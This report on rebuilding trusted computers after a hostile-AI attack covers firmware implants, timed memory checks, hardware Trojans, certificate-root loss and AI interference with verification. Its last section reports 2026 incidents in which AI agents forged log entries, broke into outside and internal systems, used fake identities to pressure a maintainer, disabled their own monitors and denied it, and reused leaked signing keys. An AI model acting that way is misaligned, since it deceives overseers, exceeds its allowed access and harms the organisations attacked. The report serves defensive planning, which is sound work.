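An owner who knew only that this group had broken in also could not tell whether unplugging the firewall would be enough. In May 2025, several government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate earlier attacks (Cisco, 2025). Cisco linked those attacks to the same group, and according to a copy of its notice on GCVE, the intruders had altered the boot firmware of some devices, which a power cut would not undo.

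The test for Firestarter was also unreliable. Cisco told owners to look for a process called `lina_cs`, but warned that a different version of the implant might use another name. A week later it added that a legitimate process with the same name sometimes gets stuck and looks like an infection. Owners also had to run the test on the suspect firewall itself.

### What reinstalling leaves behind

Reimaging replaces the software but not the owner's settings. Cisco therefore told owners of compromised firewalls to distrust the whole configuration and to replace every password, certificate and key. Otherwise an intruder who had copied a password could log in to the clean device.

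Reinstalling also leaves most firmware unchanged, and a device's own update process may accept a malicious replacement. In 2025, for example, Supermicro fixed a flaw in its server motherboards that let attackers put malicious firmware on the baseboard management controller (BMC). According to TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025), the security company Binarly then found a way around the fix and a second flaw with a similar effect. An attacker with administrator access could prepare malicious firmware that passed all of Supermicro's validation checks.

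The article calls such malware "unremovable" but later says it is difficult to detect and remove, which is more accurate. An owner may be unable to remove the malware through the server's own software, but someone with the right equipment can rewrite the flash chip from outside.

### Devices that repair themselves

Some devices can restore their own firmware. The NIST guidelines that Regenscheid drafted in 2017 ask makers to provide protection against unauthorised changes, detection of corrupted firmware, and recovery. They apply these to every part that a computer needs in order to start and operate, and define three grades:

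- A "Protected" computer resists changes. If it detects corruption that it cannot repair, it may only alert someone or refuse to start.
- A "Recoverable" computer can detect corrupted firmware and important settings, and restore them.
- A "Resilient" computer meets all the guidelines.

Recovery can be automatic, for example from a backup copy in a second flash chip, or manual, with somebody at the machine replacing the firmware. The draft allows such local updates only if the device can confirm that a person is physically present, in a way that malware cannot imitate.

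All of this depends on a root of trust, the component that starts a security task such as checking an update or restoring a backup. The draft says people must trust this component because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". Makers protect it by making it unchangeable or by having the device verify any change first. A device that meets the guidelines can therefore repair damage to its other firmware, but only if its root of trust is intact.

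The Supermicro flaws show how this assumption can fail. One let an attacker bypass the root of trust, according to TechRadar. The draft also states that somebody who steals a maker's private signing key could sign malicious firmware, and that makers need a way to recover from this. If an attack had also reached the makers, a device's report that it had repaired itself would be weak evidence. The report would be stronger evidence if the root of trust was in read-only memory, which can't be changed after it leaves the factory, although the code there could still contain a flaw.

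### Rewriting chips and replacing machines

A team that does not trust a device to repair itself can attach an external programmer to the flash chip while the machine is off, write a known-good copy of the firmware, and read the chip back to confirm the result. The team needs a copy of the right firmware from before the attack, and must keep the serial numbers and other data specific to that machine.

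The team should clean or remove every infected chip before switching the machine on, because one infected part can reinfect the others. If a programmer cannot reach the firmware in a sealed controller, the team has to replace the controller. The replacement may have the same flaw or implant if it comes from the same maker.

Replacing the whole machine avoids this work. In 2023 the security company Barracuda told customers to replace compromised email gateways, the appliances that filter a company's mail, even if they had installed its patches. Cleaning a gateway may still have been possible, but for a company that can get a new one within days, replacement is usually quicker and more certain than proving the old one clean.

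Replacing a suspect machine is usually more practical than restoring it, but after a disaster the reverse could be true. New machines might be unavailable, or might come from factories that used compromised computers, while a month of laboratory work on one old server could be worth the effort. A manufacturer's advice to throw a device away is therefore poor evidence that the device can't be recovered.

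| Remedy | What it can remove | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Code that is only in memory | The implant has already saved a copy |
| Reinstalling the software | Code on the disk | The implant is in firmware, or the old settings let the intruder back in |
| Rewriting flash chips from outside | Code in any chip that people can reach | Nobody has a clean copy of the firmware, or another part reinfects the chip |
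| Replacing parts | Code in sealed controllers | The new part has the same flaw or implant |
| Replacing the machine | Everything in the old machine | No supplier is trustworthy |

### Timing a machine to show that it is clean

Somebody still has to check that a remedy worked, and reading every chip may be impossible. *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) presents a way to check a machine without reading its chips. An outside device gives the suspect machine a calculation that it can finish on time only if its memory contains no malware.

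This outside device, the verifier, must be trustworthy and have a source of truly random numbers. The test has four steps:

1. The verifier tells the machine to fill its memory and registers (the small stores inside the processor) with content that the verifier has chosen. An infected machine may only pretend to do so.
2. The verifier sends fresh random numbers, enough to fill all the general-purpose registers.
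3. The machine combines these numbers with the contents of its memory to calculate a single number, and sends back the answer.
4. The verifier checks the answer and the time it took.

The calculation is a polynomial:

H(v) = (v₀ ⊕ s₀) + (v₁ ⊕ s₁)x + (v₂ ⊕ s₂)x² + … + (v_d ⊕ s_d)xᵈ (mod p)

Here v₀ to v_d are the words (fixed-size pieces) of memory, and x is one of the random numbers. The machine computes each s from the other random numbers. The symbol ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p, a large prime. Every word of memory contributes to the answer, and the machine cannot compute the answer until it has the random numbers.

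The machine uses a shortcut called Horner's rule, which rewrites a + bx + cx² as a + x(b + cx) to avoid calculating each power separately. Gligor and Woo proved that, in a detailed model of a computer, a program has almost no chance of getting the right answer with less memory or in less time than this method. Malware takes up space that should contain the chosen content, so to answer correctly it would have to get the missing content from somewhere else, which takes extra time or memory.

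If the answer is correct and on time, the verifier can conclude that the machine is almost certainly free of malware. For a machine with *c* processors and controllers, the chance that malware survives one test is at most 9*c*/*p*. With 16 of them and 32-bit words, this is less than 1 in 8 million, and a second test reduces it to less than 1 in 70 trillion. A short follow-up check covers a few bits that the first calculation leaves out. The verifier can then load a trusted program and use it to overwrite the disks.

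The guarantee does not depend on secret keys, security chips, or limits on the adversary's computing power. It would therefore hold against an AI that could break all present-day encryption. It covers only the machine's starting state, so any bugs in the chosen software will remain.

### Why this is hard on an ordinary PC

The proof assumes correct specifications for the chipset and every device controller, which makers of commercial PCs rarely publish in full. All the controllers must also start and finish their tests at almost the same time. Otherwise a fast controller could secretly do part of a slower one's calculation, or an infected controller not yet tested could reinfect one that had passed.

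The timing has to be exact too. Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are much faster than main memory. When Gligor and Woo switched off both caches on a small ARM computer, the calculation took 53 times as long. Malware that filled the caches before the test could gain useful time, so the machine has to clear them first. Gligor and Woo measured only the speed of the calculation, which took about 700 seconds to cover 512 megabytes, and did not build the whole system.

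Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TrustCheckpoints*, describe what they call the first working version. It ran on a RockPro64, a small ARM board, with a separate microcontroller as the timer. The board went through 192 kilobytes of its fastest memory 500 times, which took 9.6 seconds. They then simulated a single-instruction implant, which had to move one word in and out of slower memory on every pass. This added one to four milliseconds, depending on where the implant hid the word, while clean run times typically varied by about 0.2 milliseconds. Each of their three ways of judging the times caught every attack, although one gave false alarms 9% of the time in one comparison.

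Once the fast memory is clean, code there can check the rest by computing hashes. Doku and Dinda also tested all 4 gigabytes of main memory directly, which took about 28 minutes. The evidence for this slower method is weaker because one of its two statistical tests did not reach the usual threshold for significance.

A recovery team would have to prepare for this method before an attack. Doku and Dinda compare each run with times they measured earlier on a clean reference board, because theory alone does not predict a real board's timing closely enough. They also assume that nobody has altered the hardware and that the team can trust, check or switch off any part that can write to memory on its own.

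The firmware of x86 PCs can also interrupt the processor at any time to run code that outsiders cannot inspect, and Doku and Dinda regard this code as impossible to validate. The method is therefore much closer to practical use on simple boards than on PCs. A recovery team that could show one small board was clean could still use it to control the devices that rewrite the chips of larger machines.

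### Doubts about the chips

None of these remedies helps if the chips contain malicious circuits, often called hardware Trojans. An adversary cannot add circuits to a finished chip over a network. It would have to change the design or interfere with manufacturing. A hostile AI therefore could not have put such circuits in a chip made before the AI existed, although it could exploit a flaw or backdoor already there.

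People can check newer chips by comparing their circuits with the original design. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) tested this on four chips, whose smallest features ranged from 90 down to 28 nanometres. One team made 40 small changes to the design files to stand in for Trojans. The other photographed the chips with an electron microscope and looked for differences between the images and the files. It found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all in the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip.

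This is encouraging for a team that has the design files and a laboratory. But the method destroys the chips it examines, so the team has to assume that others from the same production run are alike. If somebody altered the design before manufacture, the chip will match the files and the comparison won't reveal the change. Many current processors also have much smaller features than the chips in the study, and some Trojans are designed to be hard to see. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), cited in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), describes changing the small amounts of other elements that control how silicon conducts, without altering the wiring.

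The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has developed infrared in-situ inspection, which can examine a chip without damaging it. Silicon lets some infrared light through, so a modified digital camera can photograph the circuits through the back of the chip, provided the chip is mounted with its back exposed. The images do not show individual transistors in modern chips, but they can show whether a chip contains a large block of extra circuitry. Huang suggests combining the images with electronic self-tests, because a Trojan that can fool such tests would probably need extra circuitry.

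### Old, simple and varied machines

If people cannot inspect new chips well enough, they can look for computers made before the adversary could have influenced the design or the factory. If an old computer has been on a network, the adversary may have altered its firmware later, so the best candidates are machines that have been in storage or that keep their code in read-only memory.

A simple board is also easier to make trustworthy, because it has fewer controllers that can hide code and its timing is easier to predict. Old PCs are not necessarily simple in this sense, because x86 processors have had the hidden firmware interrupts since the early 1990s. Doku and Dinda recommend hardware with open specifications, such as the Talos II, a computer whose firmware and hardware design outsiders can audit. Its owners still have to trust the factory that made the chips.

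Simple machines are slow and have little memory, so they may not be able to build a modern operating system. They could still compute hashes, control a chip programmer or run the first tools built from a tiny seed. The complete live-bootstrap chain is practical only on x86, so a team using other processors would have to adapt and rehearse it first.

If a recovery plan uses three processor families from different designers and factories, one hidden flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Several PC models with the same processor would not give this protection.

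### When hardware counts as lost

NIST, Cisco and the researchers were trying to restore or check machines, and none of them defines when to give up on a whole class of hardware. Their work supports the following indicator:

> For every type of machine on a fixed list, a team has carried out a written restoration procedure that worked in rehearsal. Every restored machine has then failed an external check that a known-clean reference sample still passes.

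The reference sample shows that the check still works. For chip reading, the sample could be a flash chip with known contents that planners stored before the attack. The rehearsal should use machines with harmless implants to confirm that the procedure removes the implants.

One failed attempt is not enough to show that the procedure doesn't work on a type of machine, because the machine tested may be broken. By the same arithmetic as for sampling a fleet, ten failures in a row show with 95% confidence only that the procedure works on less than about 26% of machines of that type, and 30 failures lower that limit to about 10%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but a mistake in the written procedure could make all of them fail. A second team should therefore repeat some of the attempts with its own equipment.

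The team should also record the step at which each attempt failed:

- If nobody has a clean copy of the firmware, the machine may still be recoverable once somebody finds one.
- If the firmware will not stay clean after a rewrite, another part is probably reinfecting it, and the team should remove or replace parts one at a time.
- If nobody can carry out the external check, the result is unknown and does not count as a failure.

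Choosing which machines to list matters as much as the tests. If the list contained only recent servers, planners could wrongly conclude that no usable hardware was left when schools, laboratories and museums still had working computers. Planners should list those machines too, and know where to find at least a few of each type.

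## When does the loss of certificate roots block recovery?

A team with a clean machine and a working compiler still has to know whether its source code and firmware files are authentic. Computers normally verify this by checking signatures, which relies on certificate roots (public keys installed in advance). Without reliable roots, these automatic checks can't be trusted, but people can still verify files by hand if they have an authentic record of keys or hashes from before the attack. The loss of roots therefore rarely blocks recovery on its own.

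### How a root passes on trust

To sign a file, its maker computes the file's hash, H(file), and combines it with a private key that only the maker should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result:

signature = Sign(private key, H(file))
Check(public key, H(file), signature) = True or False

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file. It does not show who that person was, or that the public key belongs to the right company. Computers get that information in different ways:

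- **Websites:** A browser comes with the roots of many certificate authorities. An authority signs a certificate stating that a particular key belongs to a particular website, and most authorities on the list can do this for any website.
- **Software updates:** The update program contains its maker's public key and rejects files without a valid signature.
- **Start-up code:** In a PC's firmware, a master key called the Platform Key controls who may install a Key Exchange Key. That key signs changes to two lists, one of the keys and programs that Secure Boot accepts and one of those it must refuse.

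No higher key signs a root certificate, so a computer accepts one because it was preinstalled. A replacement therefore needs either a signature from another key the computer already accepts or a person to install it.

### A misused root: DigiNotar

The Dutch government's digital ID system relied on certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue false certificates for sites such as Google and Skype. An eavesdropper who could redirect someone's traffic could use one of these certificates to pose as the real site without triggering a browser warning. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, eavesdroppers used them to spy on email and web browsing in Iran for almost two months.

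IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports 531 false certificates for 344 domain names. De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)* explains that the true number is unknown because the intruder deleted the log files. Nobody could reliably separate the false certificates from the genuine ones, so browser makers stopped accepting any certificate from DigiNotar. The Dutch government seized control of the company and warned residents not to trust the ID system, according to Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor*. The company later went bankrupt.

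The repair relied on channels outside DigiNotar. Browser makers could send updates without DigiNotar's signature, and legitimate websites could get new certificates from another authority. A reliable record of what DigiNotar had signed before the break-in might also have saved its genuine certificates.

### A leaked master key: PKfail

In 2024 the security company Binarly found the private half of a Platform Key in a public code repository, in a file encrypted with a four-character password. The firmware supplier AMI had created the key for testing and expected computer makers to replace it before selling their machines. Many makers had not replaced such keys, even though some were labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Anyone with the private half could change the two Secure Boot lists on a computer using that key and make it accept malicious start-up code.

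Binarly's *PKfail untrusted platform keys undermine Secure Boot on UEFI ecosystem* lists almost 900 affected devices and 22 untrusted keys, in firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024. Binarly reported finding the private half of only one of the 22. The presentation *PKfail* (2024) reports that owners later uploaded 10,095 firmware files to a free scanner, and 791 contained an untrusted key. These files may not be typical, since people who suspected a problem had more reason to upload them.

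CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) gives owners two remedies, installing new firmware from the computer's maker or replacing the Platform Key with a tool from Microsoft and its partners. Intel told CERT/CC that it no longer supported its affected products, so their owners could not count on new firmware.

Both remedies run on the affected computer, so if an intruder had already put an implant in its firmware, a team would first have to rewrite the flash chip from outside the machine, as with any other implant. A new key would then protect it from whoever held the old one.

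### Many roots at once: the 2026 expiry

No attack has yet removed most of the world's certificate roots at once. The closest event was the planned expiry of the Secure Boot certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011, which PCs had relied on since Windows 8. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) gives the expiry dates as 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026.

PCs without the replacement certificates kept starting normally. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) had said they would, and that ordinary Windows updates would still install. Such PCs can no longer receive new protections for the start-up process, including additions to the list of programs that Secure Boot must refuse. They remain usable but become easier to attack over time, for example through bootkits like BlackLotus.

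Microsoft had been sending replacement certificates since 2024, mainly through Windows Update, and continued after the deadline. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) reports Microsoft's assurance that a PC left on a shelf for months would get them when it next connected. But according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026), Microsoft paused the update on certain models with known faults, some of which needed firmware that their makers had not yet released.

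A few machines also stopped at a screen that required the recovery key to their encrypted disk. The key is a 48-digit number that the owner types in (Microsoft, 2025). One administrator had seen this screen on about 30 of the 2,800 computers processed so far. The organisation had stored the keys in three places, so its three-person team lost time but no data. If a PC will not start at all with the new certificates, the owner may have to switch Secure Boot off. This makes the machine usable again but removes a protection.

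Windows Update's own certificates expire on 17 May or 19 June 2027, depending on the version of Windows. PCs that don't have the necessary update by then will lose Windows Update. As Help Net Security's *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026) explains, administrators can still download the update from Microsoft's online catalogue and install it themselves.

The expiry is only weak evidence about an attack, because Microsoft had years to prepare, kept its private keys and had a working network. But it does show an expired root is a poor sign that recovery is impossible, since millions of ordinary machines may reach that state without an attack. Planners should also expect expired roots in archives, where a computer sealed for ten years may contain only expired certificates and still start.

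### When thieves have enough keys

The Update Framework (TUF) is a software update design that assumes somebody will eventually steal a key. The owners of an update service hold several root keys, and changing keys requires signatures from a minimum number of them, called the threshold. Justin Cappos, whose research helped shape TUF, wrote in 2023 that organisations often have about five root keys and a threshold of two or three. Organisations typically keep these keys on small hardware devices in safes.

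Each computer starts with a list of the current root keys. To accept the next version of the list, it requires:

1. Signatures from a threshold of the keys in the list it already has.
2. Signatures from a threshold of the keys in the new list.
3. A version number exactly one higher than the last.

A computer that has been off for years can work through every missed version of the key list in order. If thieves get fewer keys than the threshold, the owners sign a new list that omits the stolen keys, and computers accept it automatically.

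Thieves with enough root keys to meet the signing threshold can sign their own list of trusted keys. Computers check only the signatures, so they cannot tell this list from one signed by the owners. TUF's specification therefore calls for replacing the keys "out-of-band", by a route that does not depend on the stolen keys. It advises owners to assume that the thieves have also installed malware, and describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible".

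In *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction*, Xu (2023) considered a hypothetical car that accepts version 4 of the list from a thief. When the manufacturer issues a genuine version 5, the car rejects it because it isn't signed with the keys in the thief's version 4. The manufacturer then has to recall the car and rewrite its software by hand, which Xu considered unaffordable for millions of vehicles.

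Xu suggested having the cars return to version 1 and start again. Cappos objected that the oldest keys may be the least safe, because people might since have found them weak or exposed them by accident. He pointed out that the plan would also leave no secure way to retire an old signature algorithm. He added that he had not heard of an attacker obtaining a threshold of root keys.

If signing a new list takes three of five keys, the owners can no longer sign one after three keys are destroyed. Computers stop updating when their current list expires, but nobody can use the destroyed keys to send them malware, as a thief could with stolen keys. After either theft or destruction, someone has to deliver a new list by hand. TUF already needed an outside route because the first list has to come with the software, so this recovery amounts to installing the software again.

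### When the mathematics fails

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

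The US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" earlier that week, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Without the names of the algorithms, outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both.

If an adversary could calculate private keys from public ones, the effects would go well beyond those of a theft:

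| | A thief has one private key | An adversary has broken a type of signature |
|---|---|---|
| Keys at risk | That key | Every key of that type, even those locked in safes |
| Signed warnings to stop using a key | Reliable if another key signs them | Unreliable if they use the same type of signature |
| Older signatures | Reliable if people can prove they came before the theft | Reliable if people can prove they came before the break |
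| Ways to deliver a new key | A signature from any other trusted key, or by hand | A signature of an unaffected type, or by hand |

A TUF threshold would not help if all the root keys were of the broken type, because the adversary could calculate as many private keys as it needed. TUF allows different key types in one list, so with a threshold of three, owners could make sure that no more than two keys relied on the same mathematics. If each key took months of computing to break, the damage would spread more slowly, but an adversary would probably start with the roots.

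New roots should therefore reach computers while the old signatures can still be trusted. Microsoft's *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* sets out a plan to make post-quantum signatures the default in 2027. A PC that was in storage during the 2026 certificate expiry could safely update afterwards, because Microsoft's old signatures were still trustworthy. But if a PC stayed in storage until after attackers could forge the old signatures, the first update it received might be a forgery, and the same would be true of a computer in a recovery archive.

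A complete break is easy to verify if someone is willing to demonstrate it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an AI-discovered attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run such an attack and check that it recovers keys and signs chosen messages.

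A hostile AI would have no reason to demonstrate that it could forge signatures, so investigators would have to look for forgeries. One valid signature on a file that the key's owner never signed suggests that the key was stolen. Forgeries under many unrelated keys, all of the same type and some kept offline, would suggest that the signature algorithm itself had been broken.

### Hashes on paper

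A recorded hash involves no private key that an adversary could steal or calculate. To pass off a malicious file as the original, the adversary would have to find one with the same hash. For a sound 256-bit hash function, this takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A trillion computers, each trying a trillion files a second, would need more than 10⁴⁵ years.

An adversary that can act before the hash is recorded has an easier task. It can prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash, then get people to record the harmless file's hash. This takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is still infeasible, but researchers have found shortcuts for older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1. Planners can guard against this by recording two hashes of each file, made with unrelated functions.

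OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention hash functions in their statement, but there is some indirect reassurance. One of the post-quantum standards they describe as unaffected, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures entirely from SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions. If someone could easily find a second file to match a given SHA-2 or SHA-3 hash, SLH-DSA would probably be vulnerable too.

The record can be only 64 characters long. Planners can put the hashes of a million files in one list and print only the hash of that list. The list can stay on ordinary disks, because any change to it would change its hash. After an attack, someone computes the hash of a surviving copy of the list and compares it with the printed one. This requires a trustworthy computer, but one simple board is enough.

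Printed public keys are also useful because a single key can authenticate everything its owner has signed, including files that nobody thought to list. This works only while the private key is safe and the signature algorithm is unbroken. *Offline FoundriesFactory TUF Keys*, a guide to one TUF-based product, recommends printing the private root key as a backup, which protects against loss but creates another copy that someone could steal. Public keys and hashes don't need to be secret, so libraries, companies and private homes could all keep copies.

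### Where repair by hand falls short

A recorded hash can authenticate only files that existed when somebody made the record, so it cannot authenticate a security fix written after the attack. People need a new root to authenticate files made after the record. They could use the recorded hashes to establish a first known-good computer, create the root on it, and give others its public key in person or in print.

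Scale is a more serious problem, as Xu's cars show. Nobody could visit every computer in the world within a few weeks. Rebuilding can begin with a few machines, though, and their owners can then help others. Slow repair by hand would prolong the disaster, but known-good computing could still be rebuilt.

A phone or car controller may have a certificate root in read-only memory and refuse any software without a matching signature. If an adversary has the private key, or the owners have lost it, people may be unable to install a new root even with physical access. Planners should not count such a device as a recovery path unless they know how to bypass the signature check. Many PCs are better candidates because their owners can switch Secure Boot off.

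A record used to check software is useful only if the adversary could not have changed it, and an adversary that can alter a file on a website can usually alter the hash beside it. People may have more records beyond the adversary's reach than they realise. An old installation disc in a drawer contains both the software and a reference for checking other copies, and a developer's backup from before the attack may hold the source code.

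### An indicator for missing records

The loss of roots can therefore block recovery if it leaves people with no authentic record from which to start. None of the sources on certificates or updates proposes an indicator for this, but the repairs they describe suggest one:

> For at least one thing that rebuilding needs, a team has searched every listed place for a hash or public key recorded before the attack and found none that it can rely on, for the planned item or any substitute. A second team has repeated the search with the same result.

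The team should reject a record if the adversary could have altered it, or if it conflicts with another record and nobody can show which is right. It should reject a public key if someone may have stolen the matching private key, or if that type of signature is no longer secure. No one of expired certificates, a dishonest certificate authority or the theft of enough keys to meet a signing threshold satisfies the indicator alone.

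If the only reliable record is inside the recovery archive, people may not need to open the whole archive. They could take out a printed page of hashes without connecting any of the archived computers, and planners could make this easier by sealing that page separately.

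## Could a hostile AI hide these signs or fake them?

A hostile AI could interfere with the tests people use to decide whether they can rebuild. It could hide an indicator to cause a missed opening, or fake one to cause a false opening. Nobody appears to have tested indicators like these against an AI adversary. The nearest evidence comes from 2026 incidents in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) tampered with records, monitors and software.

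### What AI agents did in 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some agents had learned to make their activity logs show one command while running another, and that at least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained such false entries.

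The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research computers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 19 July the agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to take full control of the machine running their test environment, then moved through the systems connected to it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident that month. During a security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the model created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code.

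Agents have also interfered with monitoring during ordinary work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from October. One agent switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Another removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI did not know whether the agents were evading oversight or following instructions too eagerly.

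None of these incidents involved a lasting firmware implant or a compromised toolchain. The agents in the two July incidents were running with some safeguards switched off. The false log entries METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scoring program, not people. The incidents show that current AI systems will sometimes falsify evidence and disable monitors, but not that an AI could deceive a recovery team that expected it to try.

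### Failures are easier to fake than matches

A hostile AI could fake a failed rebuild more easily than a successful one, and all five indicators proposed so far consist of failures. It could cause a hash mismatch by changing just one byte during the build. To fake a match with a hash printed before the attack, it would have to find a different file with the same hash or control the computer that calculates it.

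| Indicator | Could an AI suppress it? | Could an AI manufacture it? |
|---|---|---|
| No toolchain passes diverse double-compiling, and no auditable seed leads to a working compiler | Yes, by putting the same backdoor in both compilers | Yes, by disturbing the builds on every machine the team uses |
| Rebuilt packages no longer match the recorded hashes | Only by controlling the computers that calculate the hashes, or by getting someone to replace the printed record | Yes, by changing one byte during each build |
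| No test can tell clean machines from infected ones | Yes, by hiding implants where the test does not look, so that the test still seems to work | Yes, by faking signs of an implant on machines that passed, or by destroying the references |
| Restored machines still fail an external check | Yes, by hiding in a chip that the check does not read | Yes, by reinfecting them from a part that nobody cleaned |
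| No reliable record survives from before the attack | Yes, by planting a false record that looks old | In part: it can erase or contradict online records, but it needs human help to reach paper ones |

A test failure caused by a hostile AI is a real obstacle for as long as the AI can keep causing it. The failure is misleading only if people could have stopped the interference, for example by unplugging a network cable or using different machines. A team should therefore repeat a failed test somewhere the AI is unlikely to reach before counting it as evidence that recovery is impossible. If the second attempt succeeds, the first failure was probably due to interference or an ordinary fault, and the team has found a way to recover.

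An AI might find it easier to forge reports than results. A maintainer who receives approving comments from several strangers may not realise that one AI wrote them all. After a disaster, an AI could also fake a message reporting that three laboratories had failed to restore a single machine. Teams can guard against this by delivering results in person, along with the files and chips they tested, so that others can repeat the measurements.

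### Instruments that were already offline

METR's investigators had to rely on records that the agents might have altered. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages but could not rule it out.

Monitoring tools on the same network are also exposed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents inside OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI's monitoring still triggered an alert on 19 July, and AISI discovered its own incident because its monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. Such tools can help a team notice an attack, but the team should not base a decision about the archive on them alone.

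The safest instruments are those kept offline since before the attack. A sealed kit might contain chip programmers, a simple board for computing hashes, and printed instructions. An AI that spread over networks could not have altered these tools unless it had already compromised their makers.

"Before the attack" has to mean before the adversary first got in, which may be well before anyone noticed. According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to its internal store of software packages on 26 June, and responders found the evidence on 5 July. A kit packed on 1 July, before the discovery, would still have come after the break-in. Induc went undetected for about a year and the SolarWinds compromise for more than a year, so planners should keep kits of several ages.

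A suspect machine may compromise any instrument connected to it. The team can check the instrument before and after each session by reading a chip with known contents, though an implant might be designed to pass that check. A spare that has never been connected to a suspect machine provides a better comparison.

The references need the same protection as the instruments. In July an agent tricked OpenAI's package store into saving software the agent controlled under a trusted package's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. Someone who checked only the name would have accepted the substitute, but its hash would not have matched one recorded from the original.

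### Choosing samples with dice

An AI that knows which machines a team will test can manipulate the results. Suppose the team plans to test 300 machines from a fleet of a million. The AI could clean those 300 and leave the rest infected, or sabotage only those 300 to make the whole fleet seem unusable.

If the AI cannot predict the choice, it has to affect nearly the whole fleet to get the same result. If it sabotages a share *q* of the machines, the chance that all 300 chosen machines fail is *q*³⁰⁰, which reaches one half only when *q* is about 99.8%. Similarly, for an even chance that all 300 pass an accurate test, it can infect no more than about 0.2% of the fleet.

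People can choose the machines by throwing dice rather than using a computer's random number generator, because the computer may be compromised. If they number the machines from 000000 to 999999, six throws of a ten-sided die select one. They should print the numbered list before the draw so that nobody can quietly remove machines from it. They should also keep the result off every network until they have unplugged the chosen machines.

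To check its data, METR picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. For a different estimate, it used a random sample selected by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR had no reason to think that the model chose dishonestly, but using dice to select the sample would have removed the doubt.

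Rolling dice protects the choice among machines on the list, but not the list itself. A team looking for a few clean survivors should still decide for itself which types to examine, then use dice to pick individual machines of each type.

### Teams with separate equipment

A second team adds little if an AI can mislead both teams in the same way. The teams should use different instruments and computers, get their references from different places, and avoid consulting the same AI model. They should also write down their results before comparing them.

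The July break-in shows why separate records are useful. OpenAI recovered stolen Hugging Face credentials from an account its agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and its records also contained the address of OpenAI's package store and the name of the same account. To hide the connection, the agents would have had to alter evidence at both companies. OpenAI similarly concluded that each security protection should have several independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them at once.

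### Dormant code

Dormant code does nothing until something triggers it, such as a date, a network message or, in Thompson's altered login program, a secret password.

Behavioural testing alone cannot rule out an implant. If the implant responds only to one secret 128-bit number, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A team that tried a trillion every second for a century would have about a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of finding the right one. A rebuilt computer could therefore pass every functional test, run well for months, and still contain an implant.

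Other tests can detect dormant code because it still takes up space. Comparing every byte with a reference will reveal an added implant even if it never runs. Gligor and Woo's timed memory test also works on dormant code. But a comparison misses code that was already in the reference, so people have to find it by reading the source or the finished program.

Material left behind after an attack can be dangerous even if it is not a program. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found an encrypted signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store, along with the means to decrypt it. They used the key to give themselves administrator access. OpenAI notes that the agents "did not need to maintain a persistent implant" because they could create new credentials at will. A search for implants could have found nothing while the agents could still get back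 in. A recovery team should therefore erase everything not on its reference list, including data files, and replace every key the adversary might have copied.

### AI as an aid to verification

Defenders can use AI too, and without it they may be unable to examine enough material in time. METR's report describes how three investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining more than a thousand logs, most of them extremely long. They used AI agents for most of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, and judged that the work would have been "completely infeasible" without them. AI models also discovered the EDK II flaw and can write new compilers for diverse double-compiling. A recovery team could use AI to audit source code, explain differences between two programs, and write small checking tools.

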